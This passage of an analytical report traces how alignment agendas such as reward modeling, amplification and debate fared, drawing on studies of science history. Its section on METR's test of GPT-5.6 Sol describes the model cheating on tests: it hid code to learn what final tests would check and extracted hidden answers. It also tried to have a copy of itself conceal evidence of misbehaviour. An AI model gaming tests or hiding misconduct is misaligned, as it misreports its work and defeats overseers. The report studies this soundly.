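Hubinger's 2020 comparison paired reward modeling with inspections of the system's inner workings. In the recursive version, a model also helped the people judging. In the narrow version, the system would also halt when it met a situation too different from its training.

InstructGPT kept the learned reward and little else from this list. The contractors worked from written instructions, and researchers answered their questions in a chat room, but no model helped them judge. The KL penalty only slightly makes up for the missing stopping rule. It keeps the model near familiar answers during training but does nothing when a user later makes an unfamiliar request.

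Some of this is consistent with the original agenda. Hubinger notes that Leike and colleagues mentioned feedback on how a system reaches its outputs but left it optional. Help for evaluators was essential, because the method is not recursive without it.

Ouyang and colleagues' project depended little on help with evaluation. According to a footnote, they generally told contractors to skip any evaluation they lacked the expertise for. Contractors would probably have skipped a hundred-page transit plan, for example. The tasks that recursive reward modeling was meant for therefore tended to drop out of the data, leaving mostly work that an educated person could assess. Nearly half of the requests were for a piece of text, such as a short story, and another 11% were for ideas.

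The researchers acknowledged that their approach did not directly address the problems that arise only with superhuman systems, and described RLHF as a building block for proposals that do. CriticGPT later supplied only the first step of the recursion.

Companies probably had less reason to add recursion because plain reward modeling turned out to be more general than expected. Hubinger had presented recursion as the way from narrow systems to broad ones, but InstructGPT was already fairly broad without it. It could often follow instructions in other languages and answer questions about code, although both were rare in its training data. This fits the usefulness explanation.

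### Where the reward comes from in 2026

Human comparisons are slow and expensive, so developers now combine them with other sources of reward. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) describes the move to AI feedback, often based on written rules or principles. Developers also use rubrics, lists of criteria for a particular task that a grading model checks one by one. For work with a definite right answer, a program can give the reward by running tests on code or comparing a result with a known solution. The table applies each source to the transit plan.

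| Source of reward | What it could reward in a risk assessment | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Human comparisons | The assessment that the official finds more convincing | Errors she cannot recognize |
| AI feedback | The assessment that better follows written principles, such as honesty about uncertainty | Errors the judging model cannot recognize |
| Rubric | Coverage of listed topics, such as groundwater and interest rates | Risks that the rubric's author did not think of |
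| Automatic check | Cost figures that add up correctly | Cost figures that add up but were never realistic |

AI feedback keeps the structure of the original loop, since comparisons made by an AI model can train a reward model with the same loss. A grading model can also score outputs directly. Automatic checks depart further from the 2018 agenda because they don't need a model of anyone's preferences. *Resolution* still calls RLHF today's primary alignment technique, but by 2026 the learned model of human preferences is one of several sources of reward.

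Irving expects companies to extend this training from tasks with automatic checks to tasks that need judgment. He told 80,000 Hours that they can do this simply by collecting more data. A company sees how customers use its models, notices a kind of task that the training missed, and buys or generates examples of it. This could produce very capable models but leave scalable oversight unsolved, because a person or a model still has to judge each new batch of examples.

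Some of the missing recursion has returned through AI feedback. According to Irving, companies plan to have models supervise themselves as they get stronger, while separate training tries to give the models good character so that they supervise well. The model only advised a person in Leike and colleagues' scheme, but with AI feedback it makes the judgment, and people write the principles and check some of the results. Irving thinks nobody knows whether slightly weaker models can guide stronger ones this way.

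### Whether reasoning models continue amplification

Amplification arguably also survived in commercial training, under a different name. Since OpenAI's o1 in 2024, companies have trained reasoning models, which write out a long series of steps before they answer. Amplification relied on a similar observation, that a model does better when it can use many steps of computation than when it has to answer at once. In both cases, developers use the slow process to train a better model and then repeat.

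Irving's recollections suggest that the similarity arose because some of the people who developed amplification also foresaw reasoning models, for related reasons. He told 80,000 Hours that when he arrived at OpenAI in 2017, Christiano was already writing down alignment schemes in which language models would break problems into steps. Another influence was AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, which combined a neural network's quick judgments with an explicit search through possible moves. By 2018 Irving and others at OpenAI thought that a model could pick up ways of reasoning from internet text and that reinforcement learning could then strengthen the good ones. In early 2019 he wrote a document on this titled "Language is enough to get to AGI" (artificial general intelligence).

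The two methods get their training signal from different places, however. Suppose a model solves a certain kind of math problem in one attempt out of five. If it makes 16 independent attempts, the chance that at least one is right is about 97%. A program that has the correct answer can pick out the successful attempts, and training on those makes success more likely next time. If the same model writes 16 risk assessments of the transit plan, one may well be excellent, but no program can identify it. Amplification was supposed to work in such cases without a check on the final answer, because its target was whatever a person would conclude with the model's help.

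A person also plays a much smaller part in training with automatic checks than in amplification. In amplification, a person's values enter the result through how she splits questions and combines answers, though Hubinger allowed the model to take her place some of the time, for example when it was confident. With automatic checks, a person sets the problem and the test, and the model works out the steps itself. Any steps that end in a correct answer earn the reward, even ones that no sensible person would approve.

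Developers also cannot assume that the steps a model writes out are the reasons for its answer. Irving points out that a model may guess an answer by rules of thumb and then write a convincing justification when asked, as people do. In amplification, by contrast, the assisted person reaches an answer only by working through the subquestions. A modern model's written reasoning is useful evidence for anyone monitoring the model, but it gives less assurance than those subquestions do.

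The finished models also differ, because amplification trains a model to skip the steps that a reasoning model works through for each new question.

Reasoning models therefore keep the part of amplification that makes a model more capable and drop most of what was meant to make it trustworthy. AI feedback on hard-to-check tasks is arguably closer to amplification. Recursive reward modeling is itself a form of amplification, in which a model helps judge other models' work and a person uses that help to reach her own verdict. AI feedback keeps the model's role but mostly omits the person's. Counting either development as the survival of Christiano's agenda would be too generous, although both show that he and Irving were right about how language models could develop.

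### What companies have reason to study

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, published the best direct test of the usefulness explanation. Delaney and colleagues collected 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had published between January 2022 and July 2024. The largest group, 31 papers (39%), was about improving human feedback. They also asked whether each line of research would improve a company's reputation, help it comply with regulation or make its products more useful.

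RLHF and AI feedback make chatbots less likely to offend people or give advice that a regulator might forbid, and above all they make chatbots more helpful. Debate and amplification were too early in their development to help any deployed system. Delaney and colleagues expected companies to concentrate on the more practical methods, whose benefits come sooner and are more certain.

This fits what happened to the agendas, but the count is weaker evidence than it seems. The study put RLHF, AI feedback, debate and amplification in one category, so the 39% doesn't show that companies neglected debate or amplification. It also left out unpublished work, which may be the most commercially valuable. The researchers rated incentives by their own judgment, already knowing that RLHF had succeeded.

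Commercial incentives alone also don't easily account for the second-largest category, mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain what happens inside a model. It made up 24% of the papers, although its benefits to products are indirect and customers hardly notice it. Anthropic wrote most of these papers, and Delaney and colleagues suggest that the company's values and history may be the reason. If so, a commercial laboratory can support an agenda for years because its people believe in it.

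Irving's explanation accounts for interpretability better. He thinks companies are in the habit of running experiments because experiments have succeeded for decades. He told 80,000 Hours that companies used to be rather dismissive of theory and now say they want to do it, but still don't, for cultural and historical reasons. Interpretability involves plenty of experiments, so companies with this habit would favour it even if it didn't help them sell anything. Irving concedes that the companies might turn out to be right.

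Reward modeling benefited from both the commercial incentive and the habit. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that improving current systems gave them clear feedback about what works, which they considered essential. Researchers could change the training, ask contractors which answers they preferred, and get a result that also mattered to customers. A theorist working on obfuscated arguments gets no such feedback, and no company has a product that would improve if the theorist succeeded.

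DeepMind's debate training of 2026 suggests how a neglected agenda can get a company's attention. Kenton and colleagues presented debate as a way to reduce reward hacking in training with AI feedback, a problem companies have now. If other companies adopt debate, this may well be why. They would then have reason to keep the short critique that helps with current training, but much less reason to pay for the long debates that the theory is about.

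### A model that cheated on its tests

Commercial success shows that a method improves products, but not that it can supervise a system whose work people cannot judge, and recent models have caused trouble even on tasks with automatic tests. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks, which is the length of task that the model completes in half of its attempts. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that this length is the time a person would need, not the time the model runs.

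GPT-5.6 Sol cheated so often that no single figure made sense. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits bugs in the test environment or uses a forbidden strategy instead of solving the task as intended. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal what the final tests would check. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating at a higher rate than any public model it had tested in the same setup.

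| How METR treated cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range that METR considers reliable |

The highest estimate, 270 hours, is about 24 times the lowest, 11.3 hours. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* equates the highest to nearly seven weeks of full-time human work, while the lowest is roughly level with the result for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It concluded from other test results and the general trend that the model was probably not far ahead of its best rivals.

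An automatic reward that checks only whether the tests pass would score the model the same way as the last row. It would count the hidden code as a success, and training would make similar tricks more likely. METR got its lower figure by examining how the model reached its results and deciding which methods were acceptable. That is possible when a programmer can recognize the trick, but the official could not do the same for an argument about tunnel design.

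METR did not establish which part of the training led to the cheating, so the cheating is not direct evidence against learning from human comparisons. Training with automatic checks is at least as likely a cause as the reward model, and METR notes that the wording of a task can affect how often a model cheats. The cheating does count against the broader claim that commercially successful training methods must also be good at getting models to do what people intend. Irving told 80,000 Hours that companies have tried very hard to remove reward hacking but that their deployed models still do it.

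Defenders of the commercial approach can reply that wide use exposes such faults and that revenue pays for repairing them. Irving gives an example from DeepMind's Sparrow, though he uses it to argue that good behaviour doesn't reliably carry over to new tasks. The team had trained Sparrow to answer factual questions without saying racist things. When they added training on poetry, it still answered questions acceptably but wrote racist poems when asked. A laboratory may not think to test for this, but with millions of users somebody will ask for such a poem within days. The developers can then change the training data, a kind of correction that a method found only in theoretical papers never gets.

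METR accepts a good part of this reply. It found the detected misbehaviour somewhat reassuring, because a company that catches cheating would probably also catch more dangerous tendencies, such as systematic attempts to gain power. It credits OpenAI for monitoring the model's use inside the company and for telling METR about incidents. It also approves of OpenAI's decision not to train on the content of the model's written reasoning, since such training could teach the model to hide its intentions. OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the post before publication, but METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result.

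The reply is strongest for faults that somebody notices. If a risk assessment is wrong but convincing, the official will not complain, and the company will not learn of the error until the tunnel floods years later. Because she approved the assessment, it may even be used as a good example in the next round of training.

METR also cautions that if a future model misbehaves much less, the training may have either removed the bad tendencies or taught the model to avoid detection. In some of the incidents OpenAI reported, the model had already tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR says that telling the two cases apart would require deep access to the developer's internal systems, which outside evaluators do not get in an ordinary pre-release test.

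## What happens to ideas in other sciences when leading researchers leave

Three agendas and seven job changes among their main proponents are too few to separate merit from the other explanations. The proponents also chose when to leave, and Christiano left partly because he had come to doubt his own agenda. Economists avoid this problem by studying scientists who died suddenly or were dismissed by a government. Neither event depended on whether the scientist's ideas were good, so later changes in the work are more likely to come from the loss of the person.

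### Collaborators of scientists who died

Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2010), in *Superstar Extinction*, studied 112 eminent life scientists who died unexpectedly while still doing research. According to the working-paper version, the scientists were 57 years old on average when they died and had 5,267 coauthors on the faculties of American medical schools. The researchers matched nearly all of these coauthors with people of similar age, publication record and history of working with an eminent collaborator, but whose collaborator was still alive. If output fell by 10% among the coauthors of scientists who died and by 2% in the comparison group, for example, the death would account for a fall of about 8%.

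After a star scientist died, coauthors' output fell by 8.2%, with papers in frequently cited journals counting for more. Part of that fall was the loss of joint papers with the star, but output of papers written without the star also fell by about 5%. The effect took three or four years to become clear, and there was no sign of recovery. Coauthors' last paper with the star was on average nine years old, so most weren't in the middle of a joint project.

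Azoulay and his colleagues then looked for what the coauthors had lost. The coauthors who suffered most were those whose topics were closest to the star's, which suggests that they missed the star's ideas. Coauthors did not suffer more when the star had ties to the grant committees of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, which is evidence against lost access to money as the explanation. Working at the same institution as the star made no difference either. The researchers could not rule out the loss of every kind of favour, such as the star's influence with journal editors.

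This gives some support to the proponent explanation, because even established scientists with their own laboratories produced less without a leading colleague. But their output fell by only 5% to 8%, which is far from the end of a research programme. The study also measured how much people published rather than whether ideas survived. A coauthor who abandoned the star's topic and published just as much on another would not count as a loss, although that is roughly what happened to amplification.

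A death also ends a collaboration permanently, whereas a change of employer may only interrupt it. After Irving left DeepMind in 2023, he still developed prover-estimator debate with Jonah Brown-Cohen, who had stayed there.

### Outsiders in a dead scientist's field

The physicist Max Planck remarked that a new scientific truth wins because its opponents eventually die and a new generation grows up with it, an idea known as Planck's principle. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) tested a version of it by examining who publishes in a field after a leading scientist dies.

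The study covered 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active, about two-fifths of them suddenly. For each paper that a scientist had led in the last five years of life, an algorithm compared titles, abstracts and keywords to find other papers on the same topic, and each resulting group of papers was treated as a narrow subfield. The study compared 3,076 subfields that had lost an eminent scientist with 31,142 similar subfields whose eminent scientists were still alive. It excluded these scientists' own papers, so a subfield could not shrink merely because its eminent scientist had stopped publishing.

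| Work by | Change in papers | Change in NIH grants |
|---|---|---|
| People who had written with the star | −20.7% | −23% |
| People who had never written with the star | +8.6% | +12% |
| Everyone | +5.2%, possibly by chance | +5%, possibly by chance |

The newcomers' papers were unusually influential. Among papers by people who had never written with the star, the number in the most cited 1% of all biomedical papers rose by about 38%, while the number in the least cited quarter did not rise. Most of the growth came from scientists who had published little or nothing in the subfield before, not from the star's established rivals. These newcomers worked on the subfield's main questions but drew on research from elsewhere, and their work rarely overturned what came before.

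It is less clear why newcomers had waited. Only three of the 452 stars had recently sat on an NIH grant committee and only three had edited journals, so few could have kept people out directly. Newcomers were most likely to arrive after the death of a very highly cited scientist, which suggests that they had been reluctant to compete with one. Fewer arrived where the star's collaborators sat on grant committees, though Azoulay and colleagues treat this as a correlation, not as proof that the collaborators blocked anyone.

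These findings don't show that science would be better off without its leaders. The newcomers did not publish more in total, because their papers in the star's subfield replaced papers they would have written elsewhere. Azoulay and colleagues also note that a dominant scientist may help a new field by giving it shared assumptions and methods, and they decline to draw policy conclusions.

Amplification followed only half of this pattern. Christiano's collaborators moved to other work, but outsiders did not arrive with new ideas about amplification. Leike would have counted as a collaborator in the study because he had already written a paper with Christiano, although his arrival at OpenAI looks a little like an outsider's entry.

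The size of the field probably explains much of the difference. An average subfield in the study had about 76 papers when its star died, and people who had never worked with the star had written 68 of them. American medical schools alone had more than 200,000 faculty members, some of whom could move into a field that had become more attractive. Amplification had few researchers outside its original circle, so when the members of that circle left, hardly anyone remained to take over.

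There is also little sign that leading alignment researchers discourage newcomers. Two apparently independent teams published debate experiments in 2026, while Irving was still active, and his group at UK AISI had spent the previous year trying to interest outsiders. In a small field, a leading researcher may do more to attract newcomers than to discourage them. The 2019 results could even mislead readers who took them as a reason to welcome the departure of leading alignment researchers.

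The study's use of citations to measure success is another obstacle to applying its findings to alignment. Citations show that other biomedical researchers found a paper useful, and those researchers can often check its claims in the laboratory. A paper on debate might be highly cited mainly because many people work on debate, rather than because the method works.

### Whether older scientists resisted Darwin

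Planck's remark also implies that established scientists cling to old ideas. Hull, Tessner and Diamond tested this in *Planck's Principle* (1978) by looking at when British scientists accepted the evolution of species after Darwin published *On the Origin of Species* in 1859. Those who still rejected evolution ten years later were older on average. But age explained less than a tenth of the variation in who accepted it, and many older scientists did so as quickly as younger ones. Azoulay and colleagues note that later tests have also found little evidence that established scientists are slower to accept revolutionary ideas.

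The two findings are compatible. Scientists may change their own minds readily enough when the evidence is strong, yet still discourage newcomers from more ordinary work in their field. For alignment, Hull and colleagues' result weakens the assumption that a proponent who persists must be ignoring the evidence. Christiano gave up an agenda he invented, and Irving now presents debate as one of several bets.

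But Darwin's contemporaries could examine fossils, animal breeding and the distribution of species, and by 1869 the case for evolution was strong. Alignment researchers have no evidence that decisive to change their minds. The proposals date only from 2018, and their proponents are still working, so no generational change has happened yet.

### Dismissals in Nazi Germany

In April 1933 the new Nazi government passed a law to remove Jews and political opponents from the civil service, which included most university professors. The law applied to anyone with one Jewish grandparent. Colleagues often didn't know about a scientist's grandparents, so most of those dismissed had probably not been outsiders in their departments.

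Waldinger (2012), in *Peer effects in science*, used the dismissals to find out whether scientists who stayed in Germany became less productive when they lost good colleagues. He followed physicists, chemists and mathematicians at German universities from 1925 to 1938. According to an earlier working paper covering 33 universities, Waldinger (2009), the government dismissed 13.6% of the physicists, 13.1% of the chemists and 18.3% of the mathematicians. Those dismissed included Albert Einstein and John von Neumann. Some departments lost more than half of their scholars and others lost none, according to Onozuka (2012), in *大学学部内での研究者間ピア効果*, a Japanese review of the study. Waldinger could therefore compare scientists whose departments lost colleagues with those whose departments did not.

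He found no evidence that losing colleagues in the same department made the remaining scientists less productive, even when those colleagues were among the best in their subject. But losing a coauthor of average quality did reduce a scientist's output, by about 13% in physics and 16.5% in chemistry in the working paper. This drop was confined to scientists who had published with the lost coauthor in the previous four years. Many of these collaborations were between universities, so a dismissal in another city could affect a scientist much more than one in the same department.

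If alignment worked the same way, a proponent's change of employer would do little harm to an agenda as long as the collaborations continued. Work on debate at DeepMind after Irving left fits this reasonably well. In Germany, however, the dismissals also separated coauthors. Most of the dismissed scholars soon emigrated, and Onozuka notes that they wrote almost nothing more with those who stayed.

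The finding about departments is the hardest to apply to AI alignment. German professors generally kept their posts and could continue working on their subjects after losing a colleague. Researchers at an AI company depend on their employer for computing power and permission to work on a problem, and the employer can reassign them. OpenAI dissolved Leike's team within days of his resignation. Local leadership therefore probably matters more to an alignment agenda than it did to a physicist's research in Göttingen.

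A leading researcher's departure may matter most for people starting out. *Peer Effects in Science*, another version of Waldinger's study, reports that a department's quality strongly affected its doctoral students but not its professors. The students did not yet have a professional network outside their university. Many newcomers to alignment learn the field from a mentor, as MATS participants do, so an agenda may lose its next generation of researchers when its proponent leaves, even if the established ones continue.

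### Neural networks before they were popular

These studies cover a few years before and after a leading researcher leaves, so they can't show what happens when a small group keeps an unpopular approach going for decades, as a few researchers did with neural networks.

In 1958 the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt presented the perceptron, a simple network that learned to classify patterns by adjusting the strengths of its connections. In *Perceptrons* (1969), Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that networks with a single layer of adjustable connections cannot compute certain simple functions, such as whether exactly one of two inputs is on. Networks with more layers can, but nobody then had a good way to train them, and Minsky and Papert suspected that extending the approach would achieve little. Interest and funding declined, though historians disagree about how much the book contributed.

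David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams revived neural network research in 1986 by showing that backpropagation could train networks with several layers. Backpropagation calculates how much each connection contributed to an error, then adjusts the connections to reduce it. Yann LeCun used it at Bell Labs to train networks that read handwritten digits, and banks used the technology to read cheques in the 1990s. But by the end of that decade most machine learning researchers preferred other methods, such as support vector machines, which were easier to train and to analyse mathematically.

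Hinton, LeCun and Yoshua Bengio carried on, supported from 2004 by a programme that Hinton led at the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, which brought together people who still believed in the approach. Accounts that mention only these three leave out researchers such as Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber, who published an influential network for processing sequences in 1997. Still, few people were committed to the approach, and they took it with them from one institution to another, much as Irving did with debate.

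The change came in 2012 at ImageNet, an annual image-recognition contest. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton entered a neural network whose five guesses per image all missed the right label 15.3% of the time, compared with 26.2% for the next best entry. Within about two years nearly all the leading entrants were using neural networks.

The merits of neural networks and the people who pursued them both mattered. Without those people, there might have been too few trained researchers to take advantage of better computers and larger datasets, but they would have had nothing to show in 2012 if the approach had lacked merit. Anyone who judged neural networks by their popularity in 2000 would have badly underestimated them, and judging amplification by its popularity in 2026 might lead to the same mistake.

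The history also suggests some caution about theoretical objections. Minsky and Papert's proofs were correct, but they applied to a simple kind of network, and people took them as a verdict on the whole approach. Similarly, a proof about one version of debate doesn't settle whether obfuscated arguments are a permanent limit. They may not be, if protocols like prover-estimator debate can be extended far enough.

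Alignment lacks a test like the ImageNet contest, which used a large set of photographs with known labels. Rival groups accepted the result because they could run the same test themselves. Experiments on debate also use questions with known answers, but the method is meant for questions whose answers aren't known. If a few committed researchers kept working on debate for another twenty years and it worked, it is not obvious what result would convince everyone else.

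### Forty years of Cyc

People often cite the researchers who persisted with neural networks when the idea was unpopular, partly because the approach succeeded. Few people tell the stories of equally determined groups that failed. Yuxi Liu's *Cyc* (2025) is a detailed history of one such group.

Douglas Lenat started Cyc in 1984 at a research consortium in Texas. He thought AI programs failed because they lacked common sense, and that people would have to supply it by hand. His staff wrote down everyday facts in formal logic, for example that a person cannot be in two places at once. Lenat planned a project of about ten years, after which Cyc was supposed to know enough to learn the rest by reading.

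Cyc never reached that point. Lenat turned the project into a company, Cycorp, in the mid-1990s and led it until he died in 2023. By then, according to Liu, Cyc contained about 30 million statements and had taken roughly 2,000 person-years and $200 million. Meanwhile, language models had learned much common sense from ordinary text, without using Cyc's statements.

At the end of his life, Lenat still defended his approach by pointing out that Cyc could show the chain of logic behind an answer, while a language model may produce a convincing answer without sound reasoning behind it. That may be an advantage for some purposes, but it is much less than he set out to achieve.

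Cyc lasted because it had a determined proponent and enough paying customers. Its developer, Cycorp, relied on contracts with government agencies and companies that bought particular applications and did not need the larger goal to succeed. A determined proponent and useful applications could keep an alignment agenda going too.

Around 2000, it would have been hard to tell from persistence alone whether neural networks or Cyc would succeed, but the two differed in other ways. Several groups worked on neural networks independently and published methods that others could try. Cyc remained largely the work of one organization, which kept most of its collection of statements private. Neural networks also improved as computers did, while Cyc still depended on people writing statements.

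### The hardware lottery

An idea can also succeed or fail because of the computers and other tools available at the time. Sara Hooker, then a researcher at Google, called this the hardware lottery in her 2020 essay *The Hardware Lottery*. An idea wins the lottery when it succeeds because it suits the existing hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives.

Hooker's main example is neural networks. Training one mostly means multiplying big tables of numbers, and the ordinary processors of the 1980s and 1990s did much of this one step at a time. Graphics processors, developed for video games, can do many of the multiplications at once, and researchers later found that they were well suited to neural networks. Krizhevsky trained the 2012 network on two gaming cards in less than a week. Hooker argues that until then the tools had favoured rival approaches. The programming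 languages LISP and Prolog, for instance, suited AI based on logic and symbols.

She also worries that the lottery is becoming harder to escape. Once an approach succeeds, manufacturers design chips for it, which makes it cheaper relative to the alternatives. The argument's weakness is that it is much easier to apply in hindsight. Anyone whose idea failed can blame the hardware, and usually no one can check how the idea would have done on hardware that suited it.

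The hardware lottery might explain why the three alignment agendas fared differently, but only if "hardware" is taken broadly to include other tools, since all three agendas train neural networks on the same kinds of chips. The most important tool for all three was a language model good enough to work with, and such models arrived at a different stage of each agenda. Training on human feedback failed for language in 2017 but worked two years later on a better model. Barnes had to use human debaters, but by 2024 researchers could use chatbots. Amplification's programme at OpenAI ended in January 2021, almost two years before ChatGPT, at a time when few models could have answered the transit official's subquestions.

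Software probably also helped some agendas more than others. Debate fits fairly easily into companies' existing reinforcement learning systems, as DeepMind's 2026 experiment showed, but amplification would need a different training loop.

On this account, amplification might have been a good idea that needed more time, but nobody has shown that it was. Researchers could begin to test the claim by repeating Ought's film-review trial with current models writing the subclaims and judging each step. If accuracy hardly improved, the tools of 2020 were probably not what limited the method.

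## How much survival says about an agenda's quality

Cyc lasted four decades without reaching its goal, while neural networks were unpopular for years before they succeeded. We therefore can't tell from survival alone whether an agenda is sound, which here means that it would serve its purpose of supervising tasks that people cannot judge. Survival may still be evidence of soundness, but its strength depends on how often unsound agendas also survive.

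### Survival as a likelihood ratio

Statisticians measure the strength of evidence with a likelihood ratio. For survival, this is the share of sound agendas that survive divided by the share of unsound agendas that survive. Bayes' rule uses it to update an estimate:

odds of soundness after = odds before × P(survives | sound) / P(survives | unsound)

These figures are invented to illustrate the rule. Suppose that 20 of 100 agendas are sound. Each agenda has a devoted proponent, and these proponents keep 90% of the sound agendas and 80% of the unsound ones alive. After some years, 18 sound and 64 unsound agendas remain. A surviving agenda therefore has about a 22% chance of being sound (18 in 82), hardly more than the 20% chance for an agenda picked at random from the original 100.

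Now suppose that all the proponents leave, and their colleagues continue 50% of the sound agendas but only 10% of the unsound ones. This leaves 10 sound and 8 unsound agendas, so survival raises the probability that an agenda is sound to about 56%. Fewer sound agendas survive than before, but survival is much stronger evidence of soundness.

The same method works for agendas that end. With devoted proponents, 2 sound and 16 unsound agendas end, so an agenda that ended has an 11% chance of being sound. After the proponents leave, 10 sound and 72 unsound agendas end, so the chance is 12%. The estimate should therefore fall when an agenda ends after its proponent leaves, but about one in eight such agendas would still be sound.

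| Illustrative case | Sound agendas that survive | Unsound agendas that survive | Estimate after survival | Estimate after disappearance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Devoted proponent stays | 90% | 80% | 22% | 11% |
| Proponent leaves | 50% | 10% | 56% | 12% |
| Proponent leaves, loyal colleagues stay | 60% | 40% | 27% | 14% |
| A product depends on the method | 95% | 95% | 20% | 20% |

Survival is much weaker evidence that an agenda is sound when unsound agendas often survive too. If colleagues continued half of the sound agendas and 40% rather than 10% of the unsound ones, survival would raise the estimated chance that an agenda is sound only from 20% to 24%. Debate at DeepMind after Irving left probably belongs between the second and third rows, since several of the people who continued it had worked with him. The commercial survival of plain reward modeling belongs in the last row, because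 companies would use it on tasks people can judge even if it failed on harder ones.

Multiplying these ratios is also a mistake when the events are not independent. Debate closed at OpenAI after Irving left but continued at DeepMind. These events were not independent, because the same proponent was involved both times and the DeepMind researchers already knew what had gone wrong at OpenAI. Applying the second row to both events as if they were independent would give an estimate of 41%.

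Nobody has measured how often good and bad alignment agendas survive. The studies of scientists who died or were dismissed can't provide these rates, because they measured what other people published, not whether the ideas were right. The calculation is still useful because it requires anyone who cites an agenda's survival to say how often a bad agenda would have survived in the same circumstances.

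Survival is also weaker evidence for someone who has read the research. If DeepMind's researchers kept working on debate because of a promising experiment, a reader who has already taken that experiment into account shouldn't count their decision as further evidence. For such a reader, survival is further evidence only if the people who continued knew things they hadn't published.

### Whether proponents know best

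They may well have known such things. *Resolution* says that choosing which theorems to prove and which experiments to run takes tacit knowledge, which people acquire through long experience and intensive mentorship. A proponent has seen the failed experiments that never became papers, and often knows which objections are serious and which ones a small change would fix. Proponents also give up other work to stay with an agenda. With his record, Irving could have worked on almost anything in the field when he returned to debate at UK AISI.

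If proponents with this knowledge leave when they see an agenda failing, their staying is good evidence in its favour. In the first row of the table, devoted proponents keep 80% of unsound agendas alive. If they kept only 45% alive, survival would raise the estimate to 33%. Some evidence supports this more favourable view. Barnes and Christiano themselves found and published the obfuscated arguments problem, and Christiano later left amplification over a different technical objection.

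However, that objection also applied to debate, and Irving stayed with debate. The two men knew much the same things about debate's weaknesses, so at least one of their decisions must have depended on something besides the evidence. An outsider who sees only that a proponent stayed can't tell how much the decision depended on private knowledge.

Proponents also have reasons to stay with a failing agenda. Their reputations and their colleagues' jobs may depend on it, and the people they hired are unlikely to be its harshest critics. The problem is worse because judging an agenda takes tacit knowledge, so the people best able to judge it are mostly those who learned the subject from its proponents. If ten researchers from one group all favour debate, their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than ten independent opinions would be.

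Funding can further weaken the link between survival and merit. Resolution's founders argue that a large organization gives funders one larger place to put their money and can spread the cost of security over many research areas. An agenda in such an organization can last because the whole portfolio is well funded. The founders also say that a shortage of experienced researchers to join founding teams limits how much of the available money can be used. If so, an experienced researcher can probably get funding even for a mediocre agenda.

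A proponent's decision to stay with an agenda should count slightly in its favor, mostly when that person has given up on other ideas before. The evidence would be stronger if proponents said in advance what would make them stop.

### Pursuing a theory without accepting it

A researcher can have good reasons to work on an agenda she doesn't believe in, though this report has so far treated continued work on an agenda as a sign that the researcher thinks it is sound. In *Progress and Its Problems* (1977), the philosopher Larry Laudan distinguished between accepting a theory, which means treating it as if it were true, and pursuing it, which means spending time developing it. He thought scientists should accept the theory that has solved the most important problems, but could reasonably pursue one that had solved fewer if it was making faster progress.

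Most alignment research is pursuit in this sense. A researcher can study debate for two years without believing that it will make superintelligent systems safe. A 10% chance of success may justify the work if the problem is important and few people are working on it. Irving, who doesn't think any one of Resolution's bets is likely to succeed, is pursuing debate without accepting it. An agenda's survival therefore shows that some people thought it was worth pursuing, though they may all have thought it would probably fail.

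In 1970, Imre Lakatos proposed a way to judge how a line of research is going. He described a research programme as a hard core of claims that its supporters refuse to give up, surrounded by assumptions they are willing to change when something goes wrong. The programme is progressive if those changes lead to new predictions, some of which come true, and degenerating if the changes only explain away known results.

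In Lakatos's terms, the hard core of debate is the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, at least under suitable rules. Researchers are willing to change the rules, but not that claim. Barnes repaired a known fault when she introduced cross-examination, but Lakatos wouldn't count that alone as progress. Prover-estimator debate is more promising by his standard because it depends on the claim that enough important questions have stable arguments, which could turn out to be false. If researchers look for such arguments and find them, the repair has led to a discovery. If they keep narrowing the questions that debate is supposed to answer, the programme is degenerating, however many people work on it.

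Debate's experimental record is mixed by this standard. Proponents had claimed that stronger debaters would help judges find the truth, and some later experiments with hidden texts supported this claim. But researchers explained the weaker results without hidden texts only after seeing them, and DeepMind limited the length of critiques only after long ones had misled the judge. Both responses were reasonable, and they would count as progress if they led to correct predictions about other judges and tasks.

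Lakatos accepted that a degenerating programme can recover, and that people may stay with it as long as they admit how badly it is doing. Paul Feyerabend objected that a standard with no time limit never requires anyone to stop. The long wait for neural networks to succeed shows why this objection is hard to answer.

### Why a field can gain from stubborn researchers

Asking whether each researcher is right to continue misses part of the problem, since a field may do best when its members spread out. Philip Kitcher showed this with a simple model in 1990. Suppose ten researchers have a choice of two methods. If all ten work on the popular method, it has a 60% chance of success. If only seven do, the chance falls to 55%, because each extra person adds less than the one before. The other three have a 24% chance of success with the unpopular method. If the two outcomes are independent, the chance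 that at least one method succeeds is 66%, so the field gains by splitting up. (These numbers are also invented.)

A researcher who only wants to work on the method most likely to succeed would choose the popular one, and if all ten reasoned this way, nobody would try the other. The desire for credit can prevent this. If the researchers on each method share the credit equally when it works, each of the seven on the popular method can expect 55% divided by seven, or 7.9%. Each of the three on the other method can expect 24% divided by three, or 8%, so none of them has a reason to switch. *Network Models in Philosophy of Science* (2013), a university lecture slide deck, summarizes Kitcher's conclusion as saying that scientists who seek fame may make science more successful than scientists who seek only the truth.

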